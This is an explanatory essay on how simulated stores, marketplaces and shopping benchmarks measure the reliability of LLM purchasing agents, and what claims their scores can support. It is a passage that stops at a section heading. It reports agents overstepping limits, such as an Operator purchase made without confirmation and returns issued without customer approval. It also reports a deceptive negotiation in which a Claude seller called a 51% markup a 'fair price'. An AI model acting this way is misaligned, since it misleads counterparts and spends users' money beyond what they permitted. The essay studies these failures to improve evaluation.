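# Simulated marketplaces and shopping benchmarks as tests of LLM agent reliability

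## What these tests are and which claims they can support

An LLM agent is a large language model that uses tools to act for someone, for example to search a website, message a seller or make a payment. Companies already sell agents that shop for people, and businesses use agents to answer customers and process orders. When these agents make mistakes, people can lose money. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a purchase that Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, made without the user's confirmation. Developers and researchers therefore test agents first in mock stores, simulated markets and bargaining games, where no real money is spent.

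Suppose a company is deciding whether to let an agent buy office supplies for up to $200 an order without approval. The vendor reports that the agent got 90% of its orders right in a mock store. How much weight the company should give that figure depends on the kind of test that produced it and on what the company wants to conclude from it.

### Three kinds of test

A shopping benchmark is a fixed set of shopping tasks with a scoring rule, which the tester runs on a mock store, a copied site or a live one. The line begins with a mock store from 2022. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, filled it with 1.18 million product listings from Amazon and paid crowd workers to write 12,087 shopping instructions. One of these asks for black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, with puffy soles, for under $90. The agent types a query, opens product pages, picks options such as the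 colour and presses "Buy", which ends the task. A formula then does the scoring:

```
score = type match × (attributes matched + options matched + 1 if the price fits)
                     / (attributes requested + options requested + 1)
```

The sneaker request specifies two attributes (waterproof, soft sole), one option (the colour) and a budget. An agent that buys a waterproof, soft-soled pair within the budget but in red scores 3/4, and only a full score of 1 counts as a success. The best agent of 2022, a small language model trained on human demonstrations, succeeded on 29% of the tasks, against 59% for the most skilled crowd workers. Those results are now out of date, but later benchmarks kept the design. The tester assigns the ground truth (values, costs or correct outcomes), hides it from the agent and can score the agent against it.

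A simulated marketplace is software in which agents search, negotiate and trade without real goods or money changing hands. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) introduces Microsoft's version with the example of a customer who wants a restaurant that serves agua fresca and empanadas and has free parking. The customer's agent searches the market and asks about the menu and the parking. An agent for the restaurant Taqueria El Sabor replies with its dishes and prices (the empanadas cost $10), and the customer's agent places the order. With agents on both sides, a tester can look for faults that an agent shopping alone might never show. One of them is position bias, a tendency to choose an option because of where or when it appears, such as being the first offer to arrive.

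In a negotiation arena, agents bargain under set rules, usually over a price, and the tester knows both sides' hidden limits. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) explains the setting with a kilogram of rice that the buyer could get elsewhere for $2.00 and the seller could sell elsewhere for $1.00. Any price in between leaves both better off. Each party's gain from the trade is its surplus, which is value minus price for the buyer and price minus cost (here, the $1.00 forgone elsewhere) for the seller. At $1.50, each side gains 50 cents. At $1.80, the seller gains 80 cents and the buyer 20. Welfare, the total surplus of all parties, is $1.00 at both prices, but consumer welfare, which counts only the buyers' surplus, drops from 50 cents to 20. If a study reports only the buyers' gains, a transfer from sellers can therefore look like an improvement in the market.

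In one negotiation between two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the seller offered the buyer $1.95 as a "fair price", which was 51% above the seller's true minimum of $1.29. Someone who read only the messages could not have known about the markup.

In these tests, a simulated user is a language model that plays the customer. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses one in customer-service tasks for a retailer and an airline. The scaffold is everything around the model: prompts, tools, message formats and decision code. A run is one complete execution of a test task or market. The same model in the same scaffold can give different results in different runs.

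### The case for simulation, and the main objection to it

Real markets rarely reveal the most a buyer would have paid. In a simulation, the tester knows this amount because the tester assigned it. *PrefBench* (Lei, 2026) uses this in 7,500 simulated negotiations over packages of car options. An LLM seller there can close many deals and still price badly, and detecting this requires knowing what each buyer was willing to pay, which a sales record doesn't show.

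The tester can also rerun the same market with one thing changed. Miceli-Barone and colleagues kept the groceries, models and bargaining rules fixed and varied only what each side knew about the other's limit. The better-informed side did worse, the opposite of what game theory predicts. This effect would be hard to isolate in a street market.

Simulations also let researchers test rare and harmful events. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately made tools fail with a probability of 20% to see whether agents recover from a timeout or an error message, a test nobody would run on a working payment system. Similarly, a seller in a negotiation arena can lie without cheating a real person. Finally, runs are cheap and fast. When Yao and colleagues sent their trained WebShop agents to the live Amazon site, a task took an agent under 8 seconds and a person 815 seconds on average.

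One objection to these tests is that every result depends on an invented customer, counterpart, scorer and store. There is evidence of problems with each.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept the agent the same on 115 retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with one simulated customer and 75.9% with another.

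Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Guardrails Look Effective*, point out that calling the counterpart model a "self-interested seller" does not make it one. When they told the seller in a simulated hotel market to press harder for profit, it asked more questions aimed at extracting money from the buyer but earned 33.8 units per dialogue, compared with 57.5 under the ordinary instruction. They tested three buyer profiles with two runs each, which is far too few to conclude that such instructions backfire in general but enough to show that a role written into a prompt needs checking.

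The scorer can miss the error a company cares about. τ-bench compares the final state of the shop's database with the correct one and checks the agent's messages for required facts. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent may still get full marks after issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which breaks the shop's policy. Our company is worried about unapproved purchases, and we would learn little about them from such a score.

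Of the four, the invented store may overstate agents' reliability the most, because every agent can enter it and see its prices. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) reports visits to 555 merchant sites by two automated visitors that openly identified themselves as automated. At 105 of the sites, neither visitor could read the home page. In a closer look at 330 online stores, the visitors could work out the full cost of an order, including all charges, at only 18. At most of those stores, an agent with a limit of $200 an order could not have confirmed that the full cost was within it. The merchants were publicly named clients of two payment processors, so they are not a random sample, and a company with a supplier contract may see firm totals after logging in. Still, a test that always shows the total leaves out a common difficulty.

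The objection does not invalidate every result, though. Yao and colleagues gave their WebShop agents 100 instructions on the live Amazon and eBay sites, without retraining. The agent that had succeeded on 28.7% of tasks in the mock store succeeded on 25% on Amazon and 21% on eBay. The mock store was a fair guide to how those agents performed on those sites in 2022, so it makes sense to ask which conclusions a particular simulation can support.

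### Four claims that need different evidence

Psychologists faced the same problem with tests of traits such as anxiety, which have no direct measurement to compare the score with. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) called it naive to ask whether a test is valid. They argued that one validates "a principle for making inferences" from the score, and that the same test can support some inferences but not others. Until there is evidence for an inference, they held, users should not base a final decision on the test and can at most take suggestions from it to confirm by other means.

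Construct validity concerns whether a test measures what its name and conclusions refer to. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) apply the concept to AI in *Measurement to Meaning*. They distinguish a criterion, which a tester can measure directly, from a construct, which a tester can only infer from indirect signs. For a shopping agent, "picked the right item in 450 of 500 mock-store tasks" is a criterion, and "is a reliable purchaser" is a construct. The wider the gap between the measurement and the claim, the more evidence the claim needs. In the paper's example, a system's ability to solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems is decent evidence that it can do textbook linear algebra exercises, but poor evidence that it reasons like a human expert. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) reduces the method to three questions for policymakers: what is the claim, what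 did the test cover, and do the two match?

For agents that buy, sell and negotiate, most conclusions fall under one of four claims, and each generally needs more evidence than the one before it:

1. This failure can happen. (The agent can split a $300 order into two so that each half stays under the limit.)
2. Model A does better than model B. (One vendor's agent picks the right toner more often than another's.)
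3. Changing this rule changes the outcome. (Wrong orders become rarer if the agent must state the full cost before it pays.)
4. The deployed agent will fail at rate x. (Fewer than one in a hundred of this company's orders will go wrong.)

A single run can show that a failure is possible, provided the agent caused it and not a bug in the test. One example is the Sonnet 4.6 seller that called $1.95 fair. The main objection has little force here because the customer and the store need only be possible, not typical. The absence of a failure is much weaker evidence that it cannot happen. If no agent splits an order in a thousand runs, the company learns only about those runs, with those instructions and those stores.

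To rank two models, the tester has to give both the same tasks and enough runs to distinguish a real difference from chance. The test can be unrealistic if it is so in the same way for both models. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated users were more polite than human users. If that politeness helps both agents equally, their scores will be too high but the ranking will still be correct. But it may help one agent more than the other, which could change the ranking. A five-point lead is hard to trust on a test where changing the simulated user shifts one agent's score by nine points, unless the lead holds across several simulated users.

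Claims about rules are even harder to support than comparisons of models, which can leave the market unchanged. A new rule changes what the other side does, so the simulated other side has to react roughly as a real one would. Zhu and Chang tested two rules for their hotel market: sellers may not ask about a buyer's budget or alternatives, and they may not force optional extras into the basic package. With a scripted seller that always maximised its profit, the two rules together lowered welfare by 24.5 units. With one that forced extras on buyers who valued them at less than they cost, the same rules raised welfare by 18.7 units. Buyers gained 44.0 units in both cases. The simulation therefore can't show whether the rules improve the market until someone has shown which seller is closer to real ones. The rules must also be the only thing that changes. In Zhu and Chang's first version, the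 format of the offers changed too, and they declared the result invalid.

A claim about a failure rate requires the most evidence. It needs external validity, meaning that the result holds outside the test, with other users, sites, models and stakes. The mix of tasks alone can change the rate. If an agent gets 5% of plain orders wrong and 30% of orders with an ambiguous part number wrong, it would match the vendor's figure of 90% correct on a benchmark where one task in five has an ambiguous number. At a company where half the orders have one, the same agent would get 82.5% correct. To state a rate for its own purchases, the company needs a sample of its own orders, the suppliers it uses, the exact model and scaffold it will deploy, and some comparison with orders placed with real money.

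Published benchmarks often lack the evidence for the more demanding claims. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About half of the articles (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so many rankings of models lack visible support. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks; the reviewers class shopping requests from real people on a mock website as partly real-world. The percentages are approximate because two reviewers of the same article agreed only moderately. The articles also date from 2024 or earlier, before most tests of agent markets. Newer benchmarks may well do better, but the review gives buyers of agents no evidence that they do.

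### Average success and reliability

The vendor's 90% is an average over tasks. Reliability is a different property: how consistently an agent behaves acceptably over repeated runs and changed conditions. In τ-bench, Yao and colleagues proposed a measure for the part of it that concerns repeated runs. They call it pass^k, the chance that all of k runs of the same task succeed, averaged over tasks. An older measure from programming tests, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. If the tester runs each task n times and c of those runs succeed, the estimates are

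```
pass^k = average over tasks of  C(c, k) / C(n, k)
pass@k = average over tasks of  1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. Take a task that succeeded in four runs out of five. Of the ten possible pairs of runs, six contain only successes, so pass^2 is 0.6. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 1. The generous measure suits a programmer who can try several answers and keep the one that works. Someone who sends an agent shopping pays for each attempt.

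The strict measure, which requires every run to succeed, falls quickly as the number of runs grows. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each run and the runs are independent, it will succeed eight times in a row 0.9^8 = 43% of the time. If our company places eight orders a week, more than half of its weeks will contain at least one mistake. At 99% per run, the chance of eight correct orders in a row is 92%.

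When Yao and colleagues ran GPT-4o on their retail tasks in 2024, it solved about 61% in a single run, and its pass^8, the average chance of solving a task in all eight runs, was about 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been only about 2% (0.61^8). It was higher because GPT-4o solved some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever, and the tasks it solved reliably raised the average. For the same reason, an agent that averages 90% has a pass^8 of at least 43%. It is 43% if the agent succeeds nine times in ten on every kind of order, but 90% if there are ten equally common kinds and it always fails on one and never on the others. In the second case, the company can send the kind that fails to a person.

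Rabanser and colleagues build on this distinction. To measure outcome consistency, they compute (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the task's success rate, and average over tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The first of the two imaginary agents would score 0.64 and the second 1. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, so the score means little without the success rate.

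Consistency is one of four dimensions in their scheme, which has twelve measures. Robustness is whether performance holds up when tools fail, data formats change or the user words the request differently. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety, in their narrow sense, covers how often an agent breaks a rule and how much harm follows. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on a cleaned-up set of τ-bench airline tasks and on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, running every task five times. Over those two years, accuracy rose a good deal but overall reliability rose only a little, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and a barely visible one on GAIA. Newer models broke the rules of the airline tasks much less often than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common of the remaining violations across the models.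 Two benchmarks with one scaffold each are a narrow basis for judging agents in general, and a language model judged the violations. The finding about charges is still relevant to a company about to give an agent a payment card.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that the required reliability rise with the agent's autonomy. They say an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable working on its own. They suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot to real use, and they warn against treating those levels as sufficient. By this standard, the office-supplies agent could start work now if an employee keeps reading and approving each order. Before removing that approval step, the company would need to test the agent repeatedly on its own kinds of order and count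 violations separately from the average, because a rare and expensive violation may not show up in an average. The $200 limit offers less protection than it seems to, because it caps the loss on a single order but not the number of orders the agent places.

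## Testing one shopping agent in a mock store

The simplest way to test a shopping agent is to put it alone in a mock store with fixed listings and no sellers who respond to it. Testers use such stores in two ways. They can write tasks that have a correct answer, such as "buy the cheapest black toner that fits this printer", and count how often the agent finds it, as in WebShop. Or they can show the agent a page of suitable toners, randomly vary the prices, ratings and positions, and measure which changes affect its choice.

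An agent can get full marks in the first kind of store and still choose whichever toner is at the top left when several would do. The tasks there can't reveal this habit because they are written to have only one correct answer. Many office supplies come in near-equivalent versions, so these choices could decide where much of our company's money goes.

### A store where no choice is correct

ACES, a framework that researchers published in 2025, is a store of the second kind. It displays eight products from one category, such as mousepads or toothpaste, in two rows of four. The software randomizes the products' positions, prices, ratings and tags for every trial. The tags are "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" (the store's own endorsement) and a low-stock notice. The agent gets a generic request to buy one of the products, looks at the page and names its choice. The researchers ran 500 trials per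 category with each of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

On a real site, good products tend to rise to the top of the page, so an agent that buys from the top row may be responding to the position or to the products. The mock store places products at random, so a steady preference for the top row can only come from the position.

To turn the choices into numbers, the researchers fitted a conditional logit, a standard model in economics for choices from a fixed set of options. It gives each product a score V and converts the eight scores into probabilities:

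```
V = row + column + tags + a × ln(price) + b × rating
      + c × ln(number of reviews) + the product's own appeal

P(product i) = exp(V_i) / [exp(V_1) + exp(V_2) + ... + exp(V_8)]
```

The fitting procedure searches for the weights that make the agent's actual choices most probable. Only differences between scores affect the probabilities, so one row and one column can serve as zero points, here the bottom row and the fourth column.

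For Claude Sonnet 4, the top row has a weight of 1.224, and the first three columns have weights of −0.297, 0.557 and 0.416. Suppose that all eight products are identical except for where they appear. The product in the top row and second column then scores 1.224 + 0.557 = 1.781, and exp(1.781) is 5.94. The product at the bottom left scores −0.297, and exp(−0.297) is 0.74. The eight exponentials add up to 22.02, so the agent picks the first product 5.94/22.02 = 27% of the time and the second 0.74/22.02 = 3% of the time. An agent without position bias would pick each of them 12.5% of the time. The same sum for every position gives:

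| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 11.5% | 27.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Bottom row | 3.4% | 7.9% | 6.9% | 4.5% |

The top row gets 77% of the purchases. The standard error on its weight is only 0.046, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

The weights can also be used to calculate how much a seller could raise the price before cancelling out each advantage. For Claude Sonnet 4, the weight on ln(price) is −1.623, and moving up from the bottom row adds 1.224 points to a product's score. The seller could therefore multiply the price by exp(1.224/1.623), or about 2.1, before losing that gain. The factor is about 1.9 for GPT-4.1 but only 1.17 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, because the top row affected Gemini's choices less and price affected them more.

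The three models also favored different positions. On a page of identical products, GPT-4.1's weights imply that it would pick the top-left one 37% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 chose that position slightly less often than an unbiased agent would, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the third column. A store therefore can't rely on one layout to correct for position bias in all AI shoppers, since a layout that offsets one model's bias may worsen another's.

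Tags had strong effects too. For a product that an agent would otherwise pick 10% of the time, an "Overall Pick" tag raised the share to 24.3% for Claude Sonnet 4, 19.9% for GPT-4.1 and 42.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" tag lowered it to between 7.9% and 8.9%. Responding to these cues isn't obviously a mistake, because on a real site an endorsement or a high rank may well indicate quality. ACES assigned both at random, so they carried no information, but the agent had no way to detect this.

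The position bias is harder to defend as a sensible inference, because products at the top of the page kept most of their advantage even when the researchers told the agents to ignore position. When the researchers also told them to put price first, the agents became much more sensitive to price and cared less about endorsements, but some position bias remained. Instructions can evidently change what an agent values more easily than they can stop it from favouring certain positions on the page.

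The bias persisted when the models read text instead of images. The researchers replaced the web page with a plain ranked list in a data format, similar to what an agent would get from a store's programming interface. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 then favoured the first item, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. A supplier therefore does not remove the problem by offering our company a data feed instead of a website.

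### Failures of simple rationality, and changes between versions

The same framework includes easier trials that have a best choice, to check whether an agent follows a plain instruction and takes an obviously better offer, such as the cheaper of two otherwise equal products. Newer models did better on these than older ones, but they could still miss a small advantage, such as a price a few cents lower or a slightly higher rating. These mistakes hardly matter in a single purchase, but they add up when an agent repeats them with every order.

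The agents improved on the easy trials, but their preferences did not become more stable. In one case, the position bias flipped between a model's preview and its official release. Updates also shifted market share between products even though the catalogue stayed the same. The ACES scores describe models from 2025 that their developers have since replaced, so they are not a reliable forecast for an agent on sale now. The method is still useful, and these shifts are a reason to repeat the test after each update.

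Sellers can also exploit these preferences. In one experiment, a second model rewrote one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, but was told not to invent features. The researchers compared 200 trials before the change with 200 after it, using the same shuffled pages. The new text made no statistically significant difference in three quarters of the category and model combinations. In the rest the gains were large, up to 23.6 percentage points for a phone cover when Gemini 2.5 Flash was the buyer. Each seller had one attempt and no competitors rewrote their descriptions, so the experiment does not show how much persistent sellers could gain.

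### What eight listings and a generic request leave out

The agent in ACES chooses a product from a single page of results. It cannot open a product page, read the reviews, scroll to more results or return to an earlier candidate, and it states its choice instead of clicking through a purchase. A human buyer would use the product page to check whether a toner fits the printer, but the agent has little to go on besides price, rating, tags and position. The test may therefore overstate how much position would matter in a store with more product information.

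The generic request matters for a similar reason. An agent that knows only that someone wants a mousepad has to supply the preferences itself. Our company's purchasing policy would require the cheapest item that meets the specification, from an approved supplier, delivered by Friday. The trials with the price-first instruction suggest that such a policy would change the weights considerably. The ACES weights are best read as the agent's defaults, which apply where the policy doesn't specify a preference.

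Two later studies add to these findings, though neither repeats ACES. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) let agents inspect listings before choosing. They ran 7,000 sessions with five models and compared the results with field data on human shoppers. The agents searched more widely than people do. Both were less likely to inspect lower-ranked listings, but the effect was smaller for agents. The agents were least likely to inspect listings in the middle of the page, a pattern absent from the human data.

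Wadi and Ma found that a listing's position affected the models' final choice mainly at lower reasoning effort, a setting that limits how much a model reasons before answering. Higher effort reduced the penalty for middle listings in every model that had one. A vendor who demonstrates an agent at high effort but delivers it at low effort to save money may therefore be selling a more biased agent than the one the customer saw.

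The other study, *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), measures each influence on the agent as the price difference that would offset it. In choices where only price and position differed, position was worth at most 3.2% of the price for the models that responded to price, and 14.0% for GPT-4o mini. For Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B, two small models that hardly responded to price, it was worth more than 80%. When the models worked from images, they almost always chose by position, and the researchers could no longer measure what an attractive picture was worth.

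These figures are far from the doubling of price that ACES implies for Claude Sonnet 4, and differences in models, layouts and prompts could all contribute to the gap. Neither number can replace a test of the agent the company intends to use. The company can run one cheaply by shuffling the same eight listings 200 times and counting how often the agent picks each position. An agent without position bias would pick each position about 25 times, give or take nine, while one with Claude Sonnet 4's position bias would pick its favourite position about 54 times.

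Shuffling also protects tests of factors other than position. If a tester always lists the endorsed product first, a preference for first place will look like a preference for endorsements. The usual remedy is counterbalancing, in which every option appears equally often in every position. *A Cue's Hidden Price* cautions that this produces an average over balanced orders, and that an endorsement's influence may still differ between first and last place. The average may not apply to a real site, where the order is not balanced.

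### When looking at the details costs something

The agent in ACES gets every listed fact at once, but in real stores the facts are scattered, and an agent may never fetch the one it needs. Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University built a test environment called Tool-Lab, where the agent has to request each piece of information separately. This lets the researchers see which facts it looked up before choosing.

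In one experiment, which Nordqvist (2026), in *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices*, describes, eight models chose between coffee products. The best buy was the one with the lowest price per unit of weight, which an agent can identify only if it knows both the price and the weight. The researchers varied two things: whether the instruction named the lowest price per weight or used vaguer words, and whether each lookup was free or carried a simulated charge of $10. These are the shares of sessions, averaged over the models, in which the agent chose the lowest unit price:

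| | Free lookups | $10 per lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Specific goal | 94% | 83% |
| Vague goal | 89% | 29% |

Vague wording lowered performance by only five percentage points when lookups were free, but by 54 when each lookup carried a charge. The same models mostly got the arithmetic right under a specific goal, so arithmetic was not the obstacle. Under the vague goal with the charge, they often skipped the weight and sometimes the cents in the price. Because separate fields for dollars and cents are artificial, the researchers repeated part of the test with the price in a single field, and the models still sometimes left out the weight.

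Some of this behaviour was arguably reasonable. If a lookup really cost $10, an agent with a vague goal could reasonably skip it when it would save only a dollar or two on coffee. Real agents don't pay $10 to read a label, but they do face limits on time, steps and the amount of text they can process, and the experiment doesn't show whether those limits have the same effect. Results also varied between models. The finding is useful mostly as a warning about instructions. "Find us a good deal on coffee" worked nearly as well as the exact wording until lookups became expensive, so a company that tests its wording in a store where lookups are cheap might not notice the weakness.

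Tool-Lab also shows why a tester should record lookups as well as purchases. An agent that never asked for the weight and one that asked for it but miscalculated can buy the same wrong packet. A clearer goal or a rule to check the weight might fix the first agent, while the second needs a calculator.

### What recent task benchmarks hide from the agent

Mock stores whose tasks have correct answers have also changed since WebShop, which put every requirement in the opening request. Newer benchmarks differ in what the agent must find out for itself and in how much readers can learn from the scores about why an agent succeeded or failed.

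Some tests, such as *WebMall* (2025), make the agent search for offers across several mock shops. One task is to find every offer for a particular graphics card and add them all to the cart. Another type of task gives the agent the product page and asks it only to complete the checkout, so that a tester can distinguish poor searching from trouble with the forms. The tester can show the agent each page as a text outline of its structure, as a screenshot or as both, and can give it a notepad that persists between steps. The score applies to the model with that setup, so a company that uses the same model with a different scaffold may get different results.

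*ShoppingComp* (2025) scores more than the final choice. It separately measures whether the agent named the right products, how well those products met the listed requirements, whether the reasons in its report were valid, and whether it passed safety checks. An agent might name a suitable heater but invent a reason for choosing it. A buyer who has to approve the order would want to know that, but a single success rate would hide it.

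A test can also hide part of what the shopper wants. *EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) has 662 tasks built from a catalogue of 3.7 million real Amazon products and 21.4 million reviews. Some of each shopper's requirements are in the request, though often only implied, some are in a customer profile that the agent has to open, and the rest come out only if the agent asks the right question. The agent uses ten tools instead of a browser. It can make up to 100 tool calls and ask for clarification up to ten times, and it must finish by recommending exactly one product.

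Du and colleagues fixed the correct answer in code before a language model wrote any of the text, so the model could not change what counted as correct. A task has about ten requirements on average, and an agent succeeds if it recommends the intended product or another that meets every requirement. Each requirement is labelled with its type, such as a colour, a budget or an opinion found in reviews, and its source, so when an agent fails, the tester can see which requirement it missed and where it should have found it.

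The best of seven models, Claude Opus 4.6, got 57.1% of the tasks right. All seven met the requirements in the request more often than the hidden ones, which they had to find in the profile or ask about. GPT-5.4 met 88.1% of those in the request, 69.8% of those in the profile and 70.9% of those it had to ask about. Almost every model opened the profile, so the main difficulty was using what it had read there. Average accuracy was 51.8% on tasks where the request only implied at most one requirement and 27.2% on tasks where it implied three or more. Adding explicit requirements did not have this effect, so a long list of them seems to do less harm than a short request that leaves many requirements implied.

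The two main measures rank the leading models differently. Opus 4.6 got more tasks entirely right than GPT-5.4 (57.1% against 47.0%), but GPT-5.4 met more of the individual requirements (81.0% against 76.6%). This is partly because Opus 4.6 searched longer and finished only 84.6% of its runs, while GPT-5.4 finished 99.4%. Subtracting the correct runs from the finished ones shows that Opus 4.6 recommended a wrong product in about 27% of runs and GPT-5.4 in about 52%. An unfinished search wastes some of our company's time, but an unchecked wrong recommendation costs money and leads to a return. The wrong-recommendation rates are therefore more useful for judging an agent that buys without approval.

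Every model had trouble with reviews. Requirements that depended on reviewers' opinions, such as whether a charger works with the phone lying down, had the lowest success rate of any type. Du and colleagues checked 104 failures in which the agent had retrieved some review text for the product it recommended, and found that the text contained the evidence it needed in only 28. Most of these failures therefore involved not finding the right review rather than misreading it.

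The simulated customer's clarifications come from a script that gives each hidden requirement seven to ten trigger terms and a fixed answer. The same question always gets the same reply, so differences between runs cannot come from the customer. However, the script can miss a relevant question if the wording doesn't match a trigger term. This happened with 24 of 651 well-aimed questions (3.7%) in an audit, too few to account for the gap between visible and hidden requirements. A scripted customer also never changes its mind or answers a question with an anecdote, so an agent might do better or worse with a real one.

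### A purchaser that withholds some of its needs

Visa (2026) instead used an AI agent as the customer. The payments company published results for 22 models from 12 developers on November 5, 2026. The customer shopped for televisions, laptops and a personal care appliance, which Roberts (2026), in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*, describes as a hair appliance. In one scenario, the customer wants a television, passes on a relative's recommendation of a brand and mentions a membership with a retailer. It does not volunteer its budget or its requirements for gaming and family videos, so the agent under test has to draw these out in conversation. The scenario would be familiar to shop workers, though a simulated customer may not withhold information the way people do.

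To pass a run, an agent must uncover every requirement the scenario defines and then make the correct decision, which is sometimes to buy nothing. Including cases where the agent should buy nothing corrects a weakness of tests that force a recommendation, since an agent that always buys something will sometimes waste the user's money. The rule that the agent must uncover every requirement is meant to exclude lucky guesses, but it also means that an agent fails if it buys a suitable television without asking about the budget.

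The models passed 57.2% of runs overall. According to Roberts, a Gemini agent from Google and a Muse agent from Meta tied for first at 82%, a Claude agent was third at 76%, and an OpenAI agent was sixth at 64%. The weakest model passed 28.9%. These rates are lower than one might expect from late-2026 models. The strict passing rule probably explains part of this, but the published totals don't show how much.

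Of the failed runs, 54% ended in a purchase, which is about 23% of all runs. Some of these purchases were suitable products that an agent bought without asking enough questions, so the 23% is not the rate of wrong purchases. A company worried about wrong orders would want the two kinds of failure counted separately.

Visa also reports that the five models that uncovered the most hidden needs passed 70.2% of their runs, against 44.4% for the five that uncovered the fewest. The scoring rule guarantees some of this gap, since no run can pass unless the agent uncovers every need. Better questions may also lead to better purchases, but testing that would require comparing how well the purchased products suited the customer, regardless of what the agent had asked. The five most expensive models did somewhat better than the five cheapest, passing 67.1% of runs against 50.2%.

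The test has too few runs per model to rank the top models with much confidence, but the gap between first and last place is far too large to be chance. Roberts mentions 15 shopping expeditions per agent. Visa gives 15 scenarios with three attempts at each, or 45 runs, and the published rates fit that number: 37 passes out of 45 is 82.2%, and 13 out of 45 is 28.9%. If we treat the runs as independent, the 95% interval is roughly 69 to 91% for first place and roughly 50 to 77% for sixth place (29 passes). The gap between the two is 18 points, with a margin of error of about 18 points.

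The independence assumption probably also understates the uncertainty about new tasks, because three attempts at the same television scenario provide less information about shopping in general than attempts at three different scenarios would. But all the models faced the same 15 scenarios, and comparing them scenario by scenario could separate some pairs more clearly than the overall rates do. Someone choosing between the first and third models would benefit from making that comparison, or could choose on price.

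All three attempts passed in 34.2% of the combinations of model and scenario. This is pass^3, the strict measure of consistency from τ-bench. If every combination had the same 57.2% chance of passing, pass^3 would be only 18.7% (0.572³), so some combinations are fairly dependable and others are not.

The test stops before checkout. Visa plans to add order placement and payment, the steps at which an agent could exceed a spending limit or buy without permission. Until then, a model's rank is evidence of how well it finds out what a customer wants and chooses a product. Our company would have to test separately whether the agent respects the $200 limit.

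## Running a simulated market with agents on both sides

A mock store sells toner at the listed price whatever the shopping agent does, but in a simulated marketplace the seller is another agent, which can answer a question about compatibility, lower its price, exaggerate or reply too late. Several sellers compete for each order, so buyers' habits affect how sellers can win business. If buyers' agents take the first offer they receive, a fast reply helps a seller more than a low price. One trade can also affect another. If a seller promises its only printer to two buyers, each conversation may look fine by itself, so a tester has to track the printer to notice the problem.

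Some of these effects take time to appear, so a single-round test would miss them. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) reports a market in which GPT-5.1 played experts who knew more than their customers. Almost no customers entered at the opening prices, but the experts then undercut each other, and from the fourth round onward almost every customer took part. Adding a reputation system lowered the market's total income from about $15 a round to $9.75, out of a possible $24, and customers bore most of the loss. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) presents a theoretical model of one way shared feedback can do harm. If early reports make buyers pessimistic about a caterer, later buyers may stop trying it, and no one finds out whether the reports were right.

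To study such effects, a tester has to invent much more than a page of listings. Magentic Marketplace and BazaarBench, a later simulation of a second-hand market, show how much the invented details can affect the results.

### How Microsoft built its market

Bansal and colleagues released Magentic Marketplace in October 2025 with two synthetic markets, one for Mexican restaurants and one for home-improvement contractors. The software generates the restaurant market from a list of dishes, each with an average price and a spread around it. It assigns each customer one to three dishes and one or two required amenities, such as outdoor seating, and a language model turns these into a request in ordinary English. The software then creates restaurants for each customer that all serve the dishes the customer wants, along with some others, at independently drawn prices. Only some of these restaurants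 have the required amenities. The small market has 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the medium one 100 customers and 300 businesses.

Agents can take five actions: search, send a text message, send an order proposal, pay, and fetch new messages. Only customers' agents search and pay, and only businesses' agents make proposals. A search returns only names and descriptions, so the customer's agent has to ask the businesses about prices and amenities.

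The score for a purchase is the customer's utility:

```
utility = value × fit − price
value   = α × average price of the requested items     (α = 2)
```

Fit is 1 if the order includes every requested item and amenity, and 0 otherwise. If a customer wants a dish with an average price of $11 at a restaurant with live music, the value is $22. Paying $10 for the dish gives a utility of $12 if the restaurant has live music and −$10 if it doesn't. By this formula, a customer who gets dinner without music is as badly off as one who pays $10 and gets nothing. Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities over all completed purchases.

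Bansal and colleagues compare the agents with simple rules that need no language model. One rule picks at random among the restaurants that serve the right dishes. Another picks the cheapest of these without checking the amenities, and a third picks at random among those that also have the right amenities. The optimum is the cheapest restaurant that meets every requirement. In the "perfect search" condition, the agents started with the three best matches. In "lexical search", they wrote their own queries and read the results in pages of ten. An agent that does well only with perfect search probably has trouble finding candidates rather than choosing between them. Each experiment ran five times.

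### More search results, worse purchases

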